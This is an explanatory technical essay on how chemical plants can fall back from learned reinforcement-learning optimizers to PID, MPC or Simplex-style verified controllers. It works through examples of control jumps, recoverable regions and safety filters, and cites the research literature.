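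A broken sensor makes it hard to tell whether the plant is in trouble. Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a fired heater whose measured temperature went off the top of the scale during a startup. The PID loop treated the reading as bad, switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed, and the heater nearly burned. A failed thermocouple can also read too high, and the setting was meant to keep the loop from cutting the fuel unnecessarily when that happens. Imubit disengages its learned controller when a signal critical to control goes bad. If the PID loop underneath uses the same signal, the step-down hands control to a loop with fewer ways to detect the problem.

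If the optimizer is making bad decisions, its operating point deserves little trust. Controllers trained on past data may act unsafely in conditions that the data barely cover, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025). The supplier Ai-OPs says in its guide *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that its model enters a failed state when process values fall outside anything it was trained on. The fallback controller then takes over at a point that was unusual even for the optimizer, so this is the clearest case for returning to the base case first. A gradual return is still better than a jump if no limit is close.

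An uneasy operator may have found a real fault or may only dislike what the controller is doing. Boder has seen operators switch off MPC because their shift missed the training, they preferred to run the unit themselves, or the controller lacked a constraint they cared about. Emerson's *Making Advanced Process Control Practical* (2013) adds that people naturally prefer a comfort zone away from the limits. If the measurements are steady, there is time to hold the plant and ask what the operator has seen. If a constraint is missing, this becomes a case of bad decisions by the controller.

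An equipment failure can rule out both holding the plant where it is and returning it to the base case. In *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems*, Gandhi and Mhaskar consider a valve that fails to its built-in safe position, such as a coolant valve that goes fully open. The remaining valves may then be unable to keep the plant at its normal operating point. Leaving them at their usual positions may even move the plant to a state from which it cannot resume normal operation after the repair. Gandhi and Mhaskar instead propose a temporary safe-park point. Strobhar expects nearly every unit to shut down if it loses power, steam, instrument air or cooling water.

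### Where the two answers part

When the plant's current operating point is still acceptable, much of the disagreement over whether to hold it there or return it to the base case first is about the MPC model. People who would hold the plant expect feedback to make up for the model's errors, while people who would return it expect that the gains and delays have changed too much for feedback to correct, or that a gain has changed sign. Tests at the unusual operating point could settle this, but most plants' models have been tested only near the base case.

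PID loops don't need such a model, but they need suitable tuning and valves with room to move. If the optimizer has saved steam by nearly closing a steam valve, the loop on that valve can raise the flow after a disturbance but can hardly lower it. The loop may appear to work well until a disturbance requires less steam.

The transfer to PID can also start a return to the base case without anyone noticing. Ai-OPs recommends that the output of the idle PID loop follow the learned controller's output, so that the loop starts from the valve's present position, which prevents a jump. But if the loop still has its base-case set-point, it starts to move the plant back as soon as it takes over, even if the plan was to hold the plant where it was.

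The route back also needs to be safe. Suppose an operator wants to return the tank, without its reaction, from half flow to the base case. The temperature moves toward 35°C if the operator restores the flow first and leaves the heater at 63 kW, or toward 80°C if the operator first raises the heater to 126 kW. Both operating points are at 50°C, so checking only those two points would not reveal the problem.

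An operator has to do by hand whatever the automatic layers could not. Strobhar watched an operator rehearse a power failure by going through five displays, putting a temperature controller into manual on each and setting it to zero. An interruption after the second display could have left three towers still taking in heat. He noted that one programmed command could have done the whole job. A return to the base case can also be programmed, and a tested sequence is much easier to defend than a list of steps for a busy operator. Holding the plant by hand can't be programmed in advance in the same way, because the corrections depend on disturbances that haven't happened yet.

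### Designs that try to avoid the choice

Some researchers would keep a conventional controller working the whole time. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) builds a PID layer into the learned policy, so that the PID layer handles disturbances and set-points while the neural network handles nonlinear behaviour. The paper reports better performance and robustness in simulation. A learned controller can also run beside a conventional one, with the plant receiving a weighted sum of their outputs, so operators can reduce the learned share gradually. In both designs, the conventional part is already active when the learned part stops. However, it may not be stable at that operating point without the learned part, so engineers have to test it there alone.

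Restricted operation keeps the plant within set limits while the optimizer is running, as Gamble and Gao describe for Google's cooling AI. If the limits are too tight, little remains to optimize. Boder found a refinery scheme that had long been switched off. Operators had gradually narrowed its limits until almost none of the basic controllers could move.

A more exact version bases the limits on what the fallback controller can do. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) pairs a learned policy, which supplies the performance, with a fallback controller that may be inefficient but already brings the system to a prescribed set of goal states and keeps it there. The method's guarantee depends on the fallback having this ability, which the method assumes whether the fallback comes from PID-type control, MPC or engineering practice. For a plant, whether the fallback has that ability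 is in dispute, and this is hardest to establish when the fallback is an operator with two valves, as at Yokkaichi.

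## Combining reinforcement learning with PID and MPC

A step-down is hard partly because the layer taking over has been idle. Many researchers therefore keep PID or MPC running all the time and let a learned program adjust it or add to it. Abbas (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, writes that replacing conventional controllers with black-box models is undesirable where safety is critical. Hedrick, Reynolds and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Adaptation of Model Predictive Controllers*, write that direct learned control cannot yet guarantee worst-case performance or operation within limits.

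The case for combining reinforcement learning with PID or MPC is that the plant loses little when the learned part stops, because the old controller keeps running. The size of the loss depends on what the learned part was changing. If it was adjusting a PID loop's set-point or gains, or an MPC's model, weights or horizon, the controller must either keep the last value or return to the old one when the learned part stops. Keeping the last value usually helps to hold the plant where it is, while the old value suits the base case. Engineers can make this choice separately for each setting.

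### Set-points and recipes

When a learned optimizer that only writes set-points stops, the loops keep working towards the last ones it wrote. This is safe if those were real targets, but they may not have been. Suppose the heated tank is at 46°C and should be at 50°C, and the optimizer has learned to write 56°C for a few minutes to speed up the warming. If it stops during those minutes, the PI loop will take the tank to 56°C and keep it there. An MPC layer in between would enforce its temperature limit, but it would still treat the temporary 56°C as the target.

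*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* tests a broader version on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Operators normally run such a reactor from a recipe, a list of steps with fixed numbers. This one has three phases and 14 parameters, including the slope of the feed ramp, the temperature set-point, the gains of the outer PI loop and the total mass at which the first phase ends. The learned agent sets the parameters for each phase before the phase begins, and PI loops then control the reactor until the phase ends.

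The researchers trained agents for three goals (most product, shortest batch, or both) and ran the best agent for each goal from 50 starting conditions. All three finished a batch more than an hour faster on average than a hand-tuned recipe, and none broke a limit.

If the agent fails in the middle of a phase, the reactor can finish that phase with the parameters it already has. The hand-tuned recipe would then have to supply the parameters for the remaining phases. If the learned first phase left more unreacted material than usual, the standard temperature for the second phase could release more heat than the recipe's designers expected. The paper argues that the agent should be safe because it stays within parameter ranges that experts have certified, but it does not test a batch that starts with learned parameters and finishes with the standard ones.

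### Gains that a learned program has tuned

Lawrence and colleagues went furthest in making the learned part easy to remove. As Bloor and colleagues describe it, they used a PID controller as the policy itself, in place of a deep neural network. The learning algorithm adjusts the gains, and the plant's existing PID hardware runs the control loop. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) cites a test of this approach on level control in two tanks. When the learning stops, an ordinary PID loop remains with its last gains.

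McClement and colleagues cut the training time by teaching one agent offline on many simple simulated processes. The agent can then tune a new loop without further training, although engineers still have to supply the rough size of the process gain and time constant. Ma and Zhang summarise another method that fits a model to a step test on the plant, then trains the agent on that model so less learning has to happen online.

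All of these leave behind gains fitted to the plant's recent conditions, which is an advantage for holding the plant. At half flow, the tank's dead time is twice as long as in the base case, so a good tuner would make the heater loop gentler. The gentler loop can keep working after the tuner stops, but it will correct errors slowly once an operator restores full flow. If the system instead restores the base-case gains while the flow is still halved, the loop acts strongly on a tank that responds a minute late. Whether the loop oscillates depends on its gain margin, which is how much its gain could rise before it became unstable.

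Restoring old gains can also make the valve jump. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, let an agent change each gain $K$ by a small amount $a_k$ at every step:

$$K_k = \Pi\,(K_{k-1} + a_k)$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps the result within permitted bounds. If the agent stops sending updates and the controller treats the missing $a_k$ as zero, the gains stay as they are and the output does not jump. But the paper's PID formula multiplies the integral gain by the accumulated error, so resetting the gain can make the output jump. Suppose the accumulated error is 100 degree-minutes and the agent has raised the integral gain to 0.6, which puts the valve at 60%. If a failure resets the gain to its old value of 0.4, the valve drops to 40% at once, even though the temperature has not changed.

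Garcés and colleagues tested their controllers against false data and denial-of-service attacks. The learned PID tuner needed far less training than a similar tuner for MPC, but the MPC version was strongly resilient at steady state. False data poses the same problem for a step-down as a broken sensor, and freezing the gains does not solve it.

Ma and Zhang's method comes closest to training for removal, though they designed it for another purpose. Their agent proposes a set of gains, and a model predicts the next $N$ steps as if those gains stayed fixed. The agent then receives the average reward over those steps:

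$$r_k^{pred} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{k+i}$$

Gains that work only if the agent corrects them at the next step therefore score badly. If $N$ covered an hour of plant time, the score would give some indication of how the loop would behave for an hour after the agent failed, to the extent that the model is accurate. Ma and Zhang tested the controller in simulation and in drone flights, and report better stability and tracking than with earlier learned tuners.

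### A PID layer inside the policy

In Bloor and colleagues' combined policy, the neural network takes recent measurements and set-points at each step and outputs new gains for two PID loops. The loops control a simulated reactor in which raw material A turns into product B, which can then turn into waste product C. One loop changes the cooling temperature to control the concentration of B, and the other changes the feed flow to control the volume.

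The PID layer calculates the change in each input and not its position:

$$\Delta u_t = K_p\,\Delta e_t + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\,e_t\,\Delta t + K_p\,\tau_d\,\frac{\Delta^2 e_t}{\Delta t}$$

When the error $e$ is zero and steady, every term is zero whatever the gains are. If the network fails then and the system restores the old gains, the input does not change. This version, called the velocity form, avoids the 20-point drop in the earlier example, but it does not ensure that the old gains will work when the next disturbance arrives.

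One of the simulations shows how badly they can fail. The researchers trained the policy on set-points for B between 0.1 and 0.8 mol/m³, and tuned a fixed-gain PID controller for the same range. They then gave both a set-point of 0.88, close to the most B the reactor can make. Above a cooling temperature of 390 K, the reaction that consumes B speeds up. Extra heat then adds less and less B and eventually reduces it, so the process gain shrinks to zero and changes sign.

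Both controllers became unstable there because they kept a large positive gain. On a scale where zero is perfect, the fixed PID scored −6.81 and the learned policy −4.04. A new policy, trained on a range that included the peak, learned to lower the gain, held the reactor steady and scored −2.07.

An optimizer rewarded for making B would drive the reactor to this peak. The simulation suggests that the fixed PID could not hold the reactor if it took over after the optimizer failed. However, the fixed PID in the simulation had to bring the reactor up from 0.45 itself, whereas in a step-down it would inherit the reactor at 0.88. The simulation also did not test whether the successful policy's last gains would have been enough if frozen. Frozen gains might work for small disturbances, but no constant gain is right on both sides of the peak.

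However, the reactor might not have to go all the way back to a base case. Lowering the set-point by about 9%, from 0.88 to 0.8, while the learned policy still worked would bring the reactor back into the range for which the fixed PID was tuned. This would lose far less product than a return to 0.45.

### Adjusting an MPC

An MPC has more settings for a learned program to change, and some are much easier to restore than others. Hedrick and colleagues chose the two horizons, which determine how far ahead the MPC predicts and how many moves it plans. Users can usually change these in an existing MPC, so an engineer can restore the old values by typing two whole numbers.

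The plant is a selective catalytic reduction unit at a coal-fired power station. It injects ammonia into the exhaust gas so that a catalyst can turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The unit is strongly nonlinear and slow, taking about three hours to settle in the simulation after a 10% change in ammonia. The agent first practised offline on the simplified linear model that the MPC itself uses, where a bad choice could do no harm. It then had much less freedom to experiment as it adjusted the MPC on a detailed simulation that the researchers had checked against industrial data.

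The combination tracked the nitrogen oxide target better than the standard MPC did. NETL, the US energy laboratory that took part in the work, says the approach could help where tuning would otherwise take more trial and error than plant staff would accept.

When the agent stops, the MPC keeps its model, its limits and the last horizons the agent chose. Switching back to the original horizons should not cause a large jump in the ammonia flow, because the MPC's cost function penalises large moves. Hedrick and colleagues assume that the agent chooses only from horizons that keep the loop stable. If engineers select those horizons using a model fitted at the base case, some may not keep the loop stable at an unusual operating point.

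They deliberately left two other kinds of setting alone, the weights on control moves and the model's parameters. The weights affect wear on the equipment, so a user may want to approve them. Learning the parameters requires sufficiently varied data, and the resulting model must keep the loop stable. Gros and Zanon nevertheless let reinforcement learning improve the model inside an economic MPC, which directly minimises running cost instead of the distance from a set-point. Alhazmi, Albalawi and Sarathy (2021) propose something similar for chemical reactors, where the MPC runs the plant and reinforcement learning estimates the model's parameters.

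An MPC left with these parameters has a better chance of holding the plant than one with a base-case model. But if the learning algorithm chose the parameters because they earned a high reward, they may compensate for some other error and not describe the plant correctly. They could then become misleading as soon as the operating point changes. An engineer planning a return to the base case would need to decide at what point along the way to restore the base-case model.

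*Development of Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Augmented Model Predictive Control* (2021) replaces the MPC's cost function with a learned estimate of future reward. The MPC still enforces the limits, but if the learned function is lost, the MPC has nothing to minimise and immediately needs the old cost function. Unless someone has updated that function's set-points, the MPC will start an unplanned return to the base case, as an idle PID loop can.

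Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, build the conventional controller into the network from the start. A linear MPC with fixed limits can be written as a set of simple formulas, one for each region $i$ of plant states:

$$u = K_i\,\theta + r_i$$

Here $\theta$ contains the current state and, if needed, the set-points. Braniff and Tian construct a network that reproduces these formulas exactly, then add layers that output zero at first. Training changes the added layers, so the policy starts as linear MPC and gradually departs from it. They tested the method on a pendulum and a chemical reactor with safety limits, and report that it clearly outperformed a standard learning algorithm, especially in keeping to the limits.

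An engineer can keep the original formulas as a fallback and compare their output with the trained network's at every step. The difference is the jump that a sudden switch to the fallback would cause. It is zero before training and can grow as the network learns, so operators could monitor it to track how far the optimizer has moved from its fallback. A small difference would not prove that the linear controller can hold the plant, because the two outputs may diverge after the next disturbance.

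### Adding two outputs together

When a learned and a conventional controller run side by side, a weight $w$ sets the learned controller's share of the valve position:

$$u = w\,u_{learned} + (1-w)\,u_{PID}$$

*Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (Alastanos, Hedrick and Bhattacharyya, 2022) starts with a PID controller running a benchmark reactor. The learned controller first trains on the PID's moves. As its estimate of future reward improves, its weight $w$ rises and the PID's share falls.

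Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, weights each controller by its recent performance, with the latest results counting most. The test used a model of a fuel-cell plant that switches between making hydrogen and electricity, a change that PID loops can handle poorly. When the learned controller's performance dropped in unfamiliar conditions, the system returned control to the PID loops. Both studies used models of a plant.

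Suppose that $w$ is 0.6, the learned controller asks for a valve position of 70% and the PID asks for 40%. The valve stands at $0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 40 = 58\%$. If the learned part disappears and the PID's output goes straight to the valve, the valve falls to 40%, a drop of 18 points. More generally, the jump is

$$\Delta u = w\,(u_{PID} - u_{learned})$$

The PID was therefore running the whole time, but it was not holding the valve where the plant needed it. Its integral term must now supply the missing 18 points, and that term grows only while there is an error. With a gain of 2 points per degree and an integral time of 10 minutes, the error has to add up to $18 \times 10 / 2 = 90$ degree-minutes, such as 3 degrees too cold for half an hour. Near a temperature limit, that may be more than the plant can tolerate.

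Removal also makes the PID act more strongly. With $w$ at 0.6, only 40% of each PID correction reaches the valve. After removal all of it does, so the corrections reaching the valve suddenly become two and a half times as large. Engineers tuned the loop at this full strength for the base case, but they may never have seen it act at full strength at the new operating point.

A planned removal is much easier. Lowering $w$ by 0.1 moves the valve by only 3 points in this example, and the PID can correct the error before the next reduction, whereas a crash gives it no time to do so. Bhattacharyya's automatic reversion is between the two in difficulty, because it starts when the learned controller is already doing badly and the plant may be drifting.

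Both studies aim to phase out the PID eventually. At $w=1$ the PID still calculates an output, but that output has no effect on the plant, so the claim that the old controller never stops working is true only of the software. In the example, suddenly removing the learned controller at $w=1$ would move the valve by the full 30 points.

### Giving the discoveries to a plain PID loop

The learned part does not have to run on the plant. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) use it to search for good settings, then control the plant with a plain PI controller. All of them work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing.

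The tests used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with three inputs called velocity, gain and shift. The task is to bring an output from 50 to 70 and hold it there with little energy use and wear. A normal PI loop can control the output through velocity, but it has no means of setting gain and shift. With both set to a neutral zero, the best-tuned PI loop scored −291.56 (closer to zero is better).

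The researchers then trained 50 agents with each of three learning algorithms. The best agent, trained with an algorithm called TD3, held the output at 70, learned to set gain to −1 and shift to +1, and scored −204.92. Other TD3 runs failed completely, and one drove the output to 100. So the researchers fixed gain and shift at the best agent's values, tried 100 new tunings for the PI loop and chose the best. The resulting PI controller scored −203.46, about 30% better than the original PI loop and practically the same as the best agent.

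Here there is no learned part to remove. The unusual operating point has become a second base case, with a PI loop tuned for it. This is the most direct positive result in this group of studies on whether older layers can hold an optimizer's operating point, because a very simple controller could hold it once retuned.

This result still comes from one simulation with one target. The two discovered settings are constants, but a real plant's best settings may change with the feed or the weather. Both settings are also at an end of their permitted range of −1 to +1, so the optimum may depend on where engineers set the limits. Liveline's method suits a plant whose best operating point stays the same for months. For a plant that needs new settings every few minutes, engineers would have to store many operating points, each with a tested PI tuning.

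### What the conventional structure costs

Braniff and Tian fairly object that under a learned supervisor, each PID loop still connects one measurement to one valve, however well the supervisor tunes it. A neural network without this structure can use every measurement to move every valve. It could also imitate a PID loop if that were best, so in principle a large enough network should do at least as well as any structured controller.

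In most of the published comparisons, networks without a PID layer did worse than networks with one. Bloor and colleagues trained both kinds on the same reactor, with 128 units per layer in the network without a PID layer and 16 in the other. In a test on three set-points, one of them below the training range, the network without a PID layer scored −2.08, a fixed PID −1.77 and the network with a PID layer −1.33 (higher is better). When the feed concentration changed and the controllers could not measure it, the network without a PID layer scored −1.76 and the one with it −1.38. Bloor and colleagues call the advantage over the fixed PID marginal and say it may result from how they tuned the PID.

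The gap was larger for the batch reactor. Of 288 free agents, only 58 completed all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed per batch. The best of them was slower than the hand-tuned recipe and broke limits in 1.54% of the states it visited, while the agents that only filled in recipe parameters broke none.

*Tracking control of a continuous stirred tank reactor* (2017), however, reports that direct learned control of a reactor's temperature produced less overshoot and oscillation than a PID loop tuned by a learned program, and took less time to learn. On the batch reactor, an MPC with an exact nonlinear model finished faster than any learned recipe, so the recipe structure sacrificed some performance. That MPC is mainly a benchmark, because a real plant rarely has an exact model.

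These comparisons mostly measure how easily a controller learns. A PID layer or a recipe gives the agent a sensible starting point, which matters a lot when training is short. Bloor and colleagues' combined policy trained in about 10 minutes on a laptop, and each of Gu and colleagues' agents had 35,000 steps. A company that spends months training a free network for one column might get a different result. But none of these studies shows that a plant must give up much performance to keep a conventional controller running.

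The objection is stronger where no conventional controller works, as with the two waste-heat valves at Yokkaichi. Engineers there could put a PID layer inside a learned policy, but once the learned part stopped adjusting the PID layer, they would be left with the kind of controller that had failed before.

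## Running the learned controller only where the fallback can recover the plant

Engineers who cannot make the fallback controller stronger can still restrict where the learned controller takes the plant. One method comes from research on software upgrades by Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), who described in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* how to install new control software on a running system without trusting it. In a Simplex architecture, an unverified high-performance controller normally runs the plant. A small program, the decision module, switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified before the unverified one can do harm. Seto and colleagues demonstrated this on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving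 instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The fallback controller has to take over while it can still keep the plant within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates admissible states, which satisfy every limit, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep satisfying them indefinitely. A reactor ten degrees below its temperature limit is admissible, but it is not recoverable if it is heating so fast that full cooling cannot keep it below the limit.

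### One variable and one valve

Let $x$ be the deviation of a temperature from the base case, measured once a minute, and let $u$ be the correction from a valve:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k + u_k, \qquad -1 \le u_k \le 1$$

Left alone, the deviation grows by 10% a minute. The valve can remove at most one unit a minute, so it wins only if $0.1\,|x| < 1$, which means $|x| < 10$. With the valve at its limit, $u=-1$, the distance to that edge follows

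$$10 - x_{k+1} = 1.1\,(10 - x_k)$$

From a deviation of 9, the temperature returns to the base case in 25 minutes, and from 9.9 it takes 49 minutes. At 10, the valve can hold the temperature but not lower it. At 10.1, the deviation grows even with the valve at its limit.

More generally, if the deviation grows by a factor $a$ per step, the valve can supply at most $u_{max}$ and disturbances can add up to $\bar w$ per step, the recoverable region is

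$$|x| < \frac{u_{max} - \bar w}{a - 1}$$

Disturbances of up to 0.1 shrink the region from 10 to 9. Without disturbances, the region shrinks to 6.7 if the growth factor is really 1.15, or to 5 if a fault halves the valve's range. In either case, the fallback could not recover a plant at 8, even though the readings would be the same.

The decision module has to switch before the state reaches the edge of the region. A common technique, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the region by the furthest the state can move in one step. In the example with disturbances, the learned controller's worst move is $u=+1$, which could take the deviation from $x$ to $1.1x + 1.1$. This stays below 9 only if $x$ is below about 7.2, so the decision module would have to switch there.

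A rule that checks the proposed move can be much less strict. To stay at 8.8, the learned controller proposes $-0.88$, and the worst disturbance then takes the deviation to 8.9, from which the fallback can still recover the plant. If each unit of $x$ earned an extra €100 an hour, running at 8.8 instead of 7.2 would earn an extra €160 an hour, or about €1.3 million over 8,000 hours.

But the looser rule leaves no time for a slow takeover. If the learned controller crashed at 8.8 and the correction dropped to zero for one minute, the deviation would reach almost 9.7, outside the recoverable region. At 7.1, the fallback could start two minutes late and still recover the plant. A cautious boundary therefore gives up some profit partly in exchange for more time to take over.

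### A region for several variables

With several variables, the edge of the recoverable region is a surface, and engineers usually find it with a Lyapunov function. The textbook *Underactuated Robotics* describes this function as a generalisation of energy, a positive function $V(x)$ that decreases as the system evolves. If the fallback controller makes $V$ decrease everywhere inside the region $V \le c$, the state cannot leave that region, just as a marble losing energy cannot climb out of a bowl.

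The usual choice is $V(x) = x^T P x$, which makes the region an ellipsoid. For a linear plant with fallback $u = Kx$, $V$ falls at every step if the matrix

$$(A+BK)^T P\,(A+BK) - P$$

is negative definite, which means that it gives a negative number for every non-zero state. The ellipsoid also has to fit inside the plant's limits. For one valve, requiring that it never saturates gives

$$c \le \frac{u_{max}^2}{K P^{-1} K^T}$$

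An ellipsoidal limit can catch combinations of deviations that separate alarms miss. Suppose a reactor's recoverable region is bounded by $V = 1$, where $V = (\Delta T/10)^2 + (\Delta C/0.2)^2$, $\Delta T$ is the temperature deviation in degrees and $\Delta C$ is the deviation in reactant concentration. The fallback can recover the reactor if it is 8 degrees too hot at normal concentration, or if the concentration is 0.15 too high at normal temperature. Both deviations together give $V = 1.2$, which is outside the region. The combination is harder to recover from because a hot reactor with extra reactant releases more heat.

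The calculated region can be far smaller than the real one. In the one-variable plant without disturbances, the formula gives a region of 5 for a fallback with $K=-0.2$, because the valve saturates at that deviation. With $K=-1.1$, which cancels a small deviation in a single step, the region is only 0.9. Both controllers can recover from any deviation below 10, since the saturated valve still pushes the plant in the right direction. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) avoids choosing a $K$ that happens to give a small region by calculating the ellipsoid and the fallback together in one convex optimization that allows for bounded disturbances and valve limits.

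### A reactor with MPC in the untrusted role

Chemical engineers developed a version of this for process control two decades ago. In *Hybrid predictive control of nonlinear systems*, El-Farra, Mhaskar and Christofides combined MPC with a family of bounded controllers, which are nonlinear formulas that stay within the valve limits. Each has a calculated region from which it can recover the plant. MPC runs inside that region, with a bounded controller as the fallback. *Robust Stabilization of Nonlinear Processes Using Hybrid Predictive Control* (Mhaskar, El-Farra and Christofides, 2005) extended the scheme to plants whose model is partly wrong.

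Their supervisor switches to the bounded controller at the earliest of four events: MPC finds no solution, the state approaches the edge of the region, the state gets close to the target, or a preset time runs out. The time limit is for cases where MPC keeps the plant inside the region but the state wanders without settling.

The test used a simulated reactor in which an exothermic reaction turns A into B. The target was an open-loop unstable operating point, and the controllers could change the heat supply and the feed concentration. The feed temperature swung by 8% on the absolute scale, which is more than 20 degrees for a feed near room temperature, and the heat of reaction differed from the model's value by 50%.

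In one run, an MPC without any stability condition took the reactor close to the edge of the bounded controller's region within 0.6 seconds. The supervisor switched to the bounded controller, which stabilised the reactor. In another run, an MPC with a stability condition had no solution from its starting state. The bounded controller ran the reactor for about 28 seconds, until the MPC problem became solvable, and MPC controlled the rest of the run. Another test used two fallback controllers with overlapping regions. MPC took the state out of one region, but the supervisor let it continue because the state was still inside the other.

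The switching rule worked in these runs despite large model errors, but both controllers had the same target, so the fallback never inherited an operating point chosen by another layer. The roles are also the reverse of those in a step-down from a learned optimizer, where MPC is supposed to be the dependable layer. Mhaskar and colleagues chose MPC for the untrusted role partly because its stability region is hard to calculate under limits and uncertainty. Engineers who want to use a plant's linear MPC as a verified fallback face the same difficulty.

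The supervisor also needs the full state to calculate $V$, including concentrations that many plants measure rarely or not at all. For linear systems, El-Farra, Mhaskar and Christofides, in *A Hybrid Predictive Control Approach for Output Feedback Stabilization*, added an observer, a program that estimates the missing values from the measured ones. A wrong estimate near the edge of the region can delay the switch, so the region needs another margin.

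### Switching back

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a learned controller as the high-performance controller and lets the decision module switch back to it once the system is safe and stable. If the thresholds for leaving and resuming are the same, control can flip back and forth every minute. Mhaskar and colleagues suggest letting the fallback bring the state further inwards before MPC resumes.

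In the one-variable plant, the fallback might take over at 7.2 and hand back control at 4. Bringing the plant down to 4 takes eight minutes with the valve at its limit. If the learned controller's target is still 9, the plant will soon return to 7.2 and cycle between the two controllers. Running steadily at 7 would probably earn more and wear the valve less. Repeated switching is a sign that the optimizer's target lies outside the permitted region, and an engineer should lower it.

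An automatic return to the learned controller makes sense if it only came too near the edge of the region where the fallback can recover the plant. It makes much less sense after a software fault or bad sensor data, since the state can look safe while the cause remains. BCOOLER's rule that a person must switch the learned controller back on is better for those cases.

### Planning a way back at every step

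A predictive safety filter replaces the fixed region with a calculation. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) accepts a learned input only if a model can find a path from the resulting state to a small terminal set that is known to be safe. In simplified form, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{learned}\|^2 \quad \text{with } x_N \in S_f$$

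while every state and input along the path stays within its limits. If the learned input has a path back, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the nearest input that has one. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the last plan that worked, and a simple local controller takes over at the end of that plan.

Longer plans allow a larger operating region. In the one-variable plant with terminal set $|x| \le 1$ and no disturbances, a 5-minute plan can return the state to the set from 4.4, a 10-minute plan from 6.5, and a 20-minute plan from 8.7. Engineers need to verify the simple controller only inside the terminal set, because the filter covers the rest of the operating region.

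However, the plant's PID loops would not follow the path that the filter finds. If the learned controller and the filter run on one computer and it fails, the plan is lost too, and having found a good plan doesn't show that the PID loops can bring the plant back. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a variant, model predictive shielding, that fits a step-down better. It simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state and permits the learned action only if that policy keeps the system within its limits. The simulated backup could be the plant's real PID loops, with their present tuning and valve ranges.

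Computing time is a smaller obstacle for plants than for cars or drones, because a column whose controller acts once a minute has time for far more calculation per decision. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing power, partly because filters can chatter and reachability calculations require heavy computation. The filter solves a standard quadratic program when the model is linear, but a nonlinear model makes the problem much harder to solve reliably.

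The model is the bigger problem. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from a filter's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimization with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This is more useful for a limit with some slack, such as a product specification, than for a temperature that triggers the safety system.

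A physical fault can invalidate the region from which the fallback can recover the plant. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour has departed from the model. It switches to a robust fallback when that estimate exceeds a threshold, even if the state is still well inside the region. The analysis assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it covers a fouled heat exchanger but not a stuck valve.

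### A wrapper without a plant model

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* needs no plant model and solves no optimization while it runs. It uses the critic, a network trained alongside the learned policy to estimate the total future reward from each state. The wrapper stores a reference value $v^{\dagger}$ and lets the learned policy act if the critic's present estimate satisfies

$$\hat v(x_k) \ge v^{\dagger} + \nu$$

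where $\nu$ is a fixed minimum improvement. The new estimate then becomes the reference. When the estimate has not improved enough, the fallback acts, except that the wrapper still picks the learned policy at random with a probability that fades over time. Inside the goal set, the fallback normally acts every time.

The main theorem assumes that the critic's estimates have an upper bound, which is easy to impose, and that the fallback approaches the goal set from every starting state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The wrapped controller then also approaches the goal set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. No fallback meets the second assumption in the one-variable plant, because none can recover from a deviation above 10. Engineers would first have to confine the plant to recoverable states by other means, such as a Simplex rule. The wrapper also does not prevent the plant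 from violating limits, so the plant could pass through a temperature that trips the safety system on its way to the goal.

The proof also depends on using the learned policy less and less over time. If the critic's estimate starts at −50, cannot exceed zero and must improve by 0.5 each time the improvement rule selects the learned policy, the rule can select it at most 100 times. If the probability of selecting it at random starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, random selection adds at most 100 more uses on average. With one decision a minute, the learned policy would control the plant for little more than three hours in total. That may be enough for a startup or a change of product, but over months of steady running the fallback would make almost all the decisions.

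A further result gives an upper bound of $(T+1)\Delta/R$ on the chance that the system strays further than $R$ from the goal set during $T$ steps, where $\Delta$ is a limit on the average distance from that set. Over a day of one-minute steps, the bound is below 1 only if $R$ is more than 1,400 times $\Delta$, so it is too loose to be of much use to a plant engineer.

The researchers tested the wrapper with learned policies of poor, medium and good quality on four simulations: a pendulum, a cart that swings up a pole, an underwater vehicle and a treasure-collecting robot. They report effective performance and the highest possible observed rate of reaching the goal. All four tasks have a clear goal, but engineers would have to choose one for a chemical plant that an optimizer keeps adjusting for profit.

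### Return to whose target?

All these guarantees concern the fallback's own target or a safe set chosen in advance. The backup controller in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), for example, returns the system to its safe set within $N$ steps. If the optimizer fails at a deviation of 7 in the one-variable plant, a fallback with its target at zero can bring the temperature back to the base case in 13 minutes. This fully meets the fallback's guarantee, even though the plant is no longer at the optimizer's operating point.

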